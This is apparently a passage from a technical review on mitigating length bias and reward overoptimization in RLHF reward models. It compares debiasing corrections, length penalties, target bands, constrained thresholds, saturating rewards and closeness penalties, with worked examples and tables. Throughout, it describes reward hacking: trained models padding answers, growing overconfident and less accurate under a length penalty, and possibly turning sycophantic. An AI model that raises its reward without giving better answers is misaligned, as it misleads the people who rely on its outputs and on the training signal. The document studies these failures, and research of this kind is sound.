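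A more flexible correction can do more damage if people really do prefer a moderate amount of something. Suppose a is length in the earlier example, where an answer's value is 10a − a². If answer lengths are spread evenly from 0 to 10, the correlation between value and length is zero, so a method that checks only for a linear relationship would leave this correct reward unchanged. FiMi-RM's small network would fit the curve, and the third stage would remove it from the reward.

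The assumption applies to the average over all prompts, because the small network is given the length but not the question. A reward model could still score long answers higher for tutorial requests if it scored short answers higher for quick questions by enough to offset this. However, a method that removes only the average can't determine whether a particular answer is the right length for its prompt.

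Subtracting the overall trend between length and score can create a new bias. Suppose tutorial requests get long answers with high scores and quick questions get short answers with low scores, but length makes no difference to the score among answers to the same question. Length and score are still correlated across all the answers, so subtracting the trend will favour the shortest answer to every question.

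Lamparth and colleagues found a similar pattern when they retested a correction published by Huang and co-workers, which estimates the effect of length from answers of similar length. Across five reward models, the correction cut the average strength of the overall correlation between length and reward on open-ended prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newest models then tended to score shorter answers higher, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original bias. Training and best-of-N compare answers to the same prompt, so the correlation within prompts matters more than the overall one.

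### Reward models that now penalise length

Developers of newer reward models have also tried to remove length bias by choosing their training data carefully. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem they used a correct answer (171 words on average), a wrong answer (184) and a wordier version of the correct answer (477). They allowed a reward model some sensitivity to length, as long as extra words did not make it favour a wrong answer over a right one.

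All five models failed this test, but in different directions. The oldest, based on DeBERTa, chose the correct answer more often when it was wordy. Several newer models chose a wordy correct answer less often, so they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one. Their developers had used data selected to remove the preference for wordiness, and seem to have overcorrected.

Using the method they also applied to hedging, Fein and colleagues then removed the component of each model's internal activity that distinguished wordy answers from short ones. This reduced the old model's bias towards long answers and the newer models' bias against them. With 64 candidate answers per prompt, the average strength of the within-prompt correlation between length and score fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models fell from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent.

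Biases other than length also persisted in the newer models. All five reward models favoured answers in certain positions in a list, and their scores varied slightly with how closely an answer resembled a particular language model's style.

### When the pressure moves elsewhere

A length correction that works can still make answers worse in another way, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning on a leading reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting. The table compares the runs with no penalty to those with the 8-point penalty.

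| Measure | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer carries more confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened answers by a sixth, but the model also became more confident and much less accurate on open questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes. The model probably became more confident because hedges add length and reward models already score them low, so dropping them can raise the reward in two ways. Accuracy may have fallen for a separate reason, since shorter answers also leave less room to work out a fact.

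A length penalty could also make a model more sycophantic. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for model and prompt. But in the training experiment, the penalty did not measurably change how often the model gave in to users.

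This result comes from one small language model and one reward model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to others. But developers could easily miss a similar effect elsewhere, because none of the published corrections reviewed came with measurements of confidence after training.

### Targets, bands and thresholds

A developer who knows the right length can reward it directly. One method in the comparison by Li and colleagues subtracts the distance between an answer's length and a target from the reward, so the reward peaks sharply at the target. Others apply no penalty up to a threshold and a growing or constant one after it.

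The right length is hard to set because it depends on the prompt. In tests by Li and colleagues, a limit of about 4,000 tokens cut length by three-quarters on a broad set of mathematics problems and lowered accuracy only from 87.2 to 86.5 per cent. On harder competition problems, the same limit lowered accuracy from 41.0 to 32.5 per cent.

*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) avoids this by setting a separate band for each prompt. It trains a model to write like real users, so it uses the length of the user's actual message as the target. Messages within a certain ratio of that length receive no penalty. Outside the band, the penalty grows linearly up to a cap, and more steeply for messages that are too short. Most chatbot prompts don't come with a reference answer of the right length, so a developer would have to estimate the band.

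A band also works only if its penalty is stronger than the reward model's bias. Suppose the reward rises by 1 point per 100 words, and the developer chooses a band from 150 to 300 words. With a penalty of 3 points per 100 words outside the band, the best length is 300 words. With a penalty of 0.5 points per 100 words, the total reward keeps rising beyond the band. If the developer caps the steeper penalty at a total of 6 points, every answer over 900 words scores higher than one of 300 words, so the developer also needs a hard limit on length.

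Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, set thresholds on reward scores instead of on length. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations using two automatic rewards, one for resembling the wording of a human reply and one for matching its intent, such as asking a question. As training increased either reward, a separate evaluation score rose and then fell. This score combined other automatic measures of quality and variety and used no human ratings. The researchers used the value of each reward at which the evaluation score peaked, which they called a proxy point, as the threshold for that reward.

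Their most successful method keeps the language model as close as possible to the starting model while requiring each average reward to equal its threshold. To enforce this, each reward has a weight that rises while the average is below the threshold and falls while it is above. The weight can become negative, so training can lower a reward that has overshot. In another version, each average reward only had to reach or exceed its threshold. The weights then could not become negative, and the intent reward drifted past its proxy point.

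Both versions beat ordinary training on the evaluation score, but the choice of threshold mattered. Thresholds 10 per cent too low gave faster progress at first but a lower final score, while thresholds 10 per cent too high pushed the model past the useful range.

The main difficulty is finding the thresholds, which requires at least occasional access to the true evaluation. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes setting them for a learned reward model by repeatedly training language models without a closeness penalty, noting when a trusted evaluator's scores began to fall, and using the most conservative of the resulting thresholds.

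Constraints of this kind also apply to averages. If a developer required an average length of 200 words, a model could comply by writing 50 words half the time and 350 the other half, even if every reader wanted 200.

### Rewards that level off

Another way to weaken the push towards excess is to make high scores count for less. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, replace the reward r with

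1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r₀))),

where r₀ is the reward model's score for an answer from the starting model. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this is the predicted chance that the new answer beats the starting model's. It rises quickly at first, then flattens out and never exceeds 1.

Suppose the reward model adds one point for each level of length, the starting model writes at level 3, and readers like level 5 best. The table compares the plain reward, the saturating reward, the plain reward with a ceiling of 5, and the hill-shaped reward −(x − 5)², where x is the level.

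| Level | Plain | Saturating | Ceiling of 5 | Hill-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.500 | 3 | −4 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.881 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.953 | 5 | −1 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.993 | 5 | −9 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.999 | 5 | −25 |

Going from level 8 to level 10 adds 2 points to the plain reward but only 0.006 to the saturating one, so the saturating reward barely pushes the model higher. However, a model already at level 8 would lose 0.112 of that reward by returning to level 5. Under the ceiling, it would neither gain nor lose by returning. Only the hill-shaped reward pushes it back, with a gain of 9 points.

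Fu and colleagues found that saturation can still help a great deal. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model by reinforcement learning and had another language model compare its answers with the starting model's, with an adjustment for length. After one pass through the data, the model trained on the plain reward won 0.1 per cent of comparisons, while the one trained on the saturating reward won 70.8 per cent. Answers from the model trained on the saturating reward were about a third longer than the starting model's, so saturation limited the growth in length but did not prevent it.

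ODIN's quality score did no better than the plain reward in the same test. The model trained on it won no comparisons, and its answers were four times as long as the starting model's. So a score can be uncorrelated with length in its training data and still lead to very long answers under reinforcement learning.

The saturating reward did little to improve the model's peak quality during training. It mainly kept the model good for longer, which makes it easier to stop training at a suitable point. It made little difference for Qwen3-4B, one of the four models tested, which did not collapse under the plain reward either.

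Fu and colleagues suggest stopping training when the reward levels off, because their models still had high win rates at that point. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns that quality can start to fall while the reward is still rising. In the table, the saturating reward is still rising at level 5, so a developer who waited for it to flatten would stop too late.

Saturation also applies to the whole score, so once an answer scores well, making it more accurate raises the reward as little as adding another paragraph of padding.

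### Staying close to the starting model

A stronger closeness penalty slows the growth of every attribute, including the ones people want more of. Suppose the starting model's answers have a bell-shaped distribution of lengths with mean m and standard deviation s, and the reward rises by w per unit of length. With β as the price of moving away from the starting model, the best policy has an average length of

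m + ws²/β.

If m is 3 and both s and w are 1, the average is 4 when β is 1, 5 when β is 0.5 and 7 when β is 0.25. A developer whose users like level 5 best could get the right average by choosing β = 0.5. But if users wanted level 3 for some prompts, the same setting would overshoot by two levels. If the starting model wrote at level 6, no value of β would bring it down to 5. With a hill-shaped reward that peaks at 5, the average would lie between the starting level and 5 for every β.

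The same formula implies that doubling β halves the gain in accuracy as well as the growth in length, if accuracy varies independently of length and the reward also rises linearly with accuracy.

A stronger closeness penalty can be worthwhile when a reward model is unreliable. When Fu and colleagues raised the penalty from 0.01 to 0.1, the reward model's scores fell but the model's win rate rose. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) concludes that such a penalty has not been enough by itself to prevent reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without giving better answers.

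Coste et al. (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, combined a small closeness penalty with several reward models whose scores were merged cautiously. This prevented the decline in quality without reducing performance. The method works best when the reward models make different mistakes. If they all learned from the same short answers that longer is better, they would probably all make the same mistake.

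The remedies in this table all keep an ordinary reward model, but each makes its own assumption about what people want.

| Remedy | What it assumes about the true preference | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price per word | The reward model overvalues every extra word by the same amount | Answers become too short, or the model changes in another way, such as sounding more confident |
| Multiplying by a length factor | The shorter of two equally good answers is better | It favours brevity even when readers want more explanation |
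| Separate length and quality scores | Quality has no straight-line relationship with length | It can miss a curved bias, and answers can still grow under reinforcement learning |
| FiMi-RM | People are indifferent to length on average | It can flatten a real preference, including a real peak |
| Target or band | The developer knows the right range for each prompt | The range is wrong, or the penalty is too weak to hold the model inside it |
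| Threshold on the average reward | A higher score means a better answer up to a known point | Finding the point requires trusted evaluations, and a good average can hide bad answers |
| Saturating reward | More is always better, but by less and less | It doesn't bring back a model that has overshot |
| Closeness to the starting model | The best level is near the starting model's | It limits real improvements and can't correct a starting model that already overshoots |
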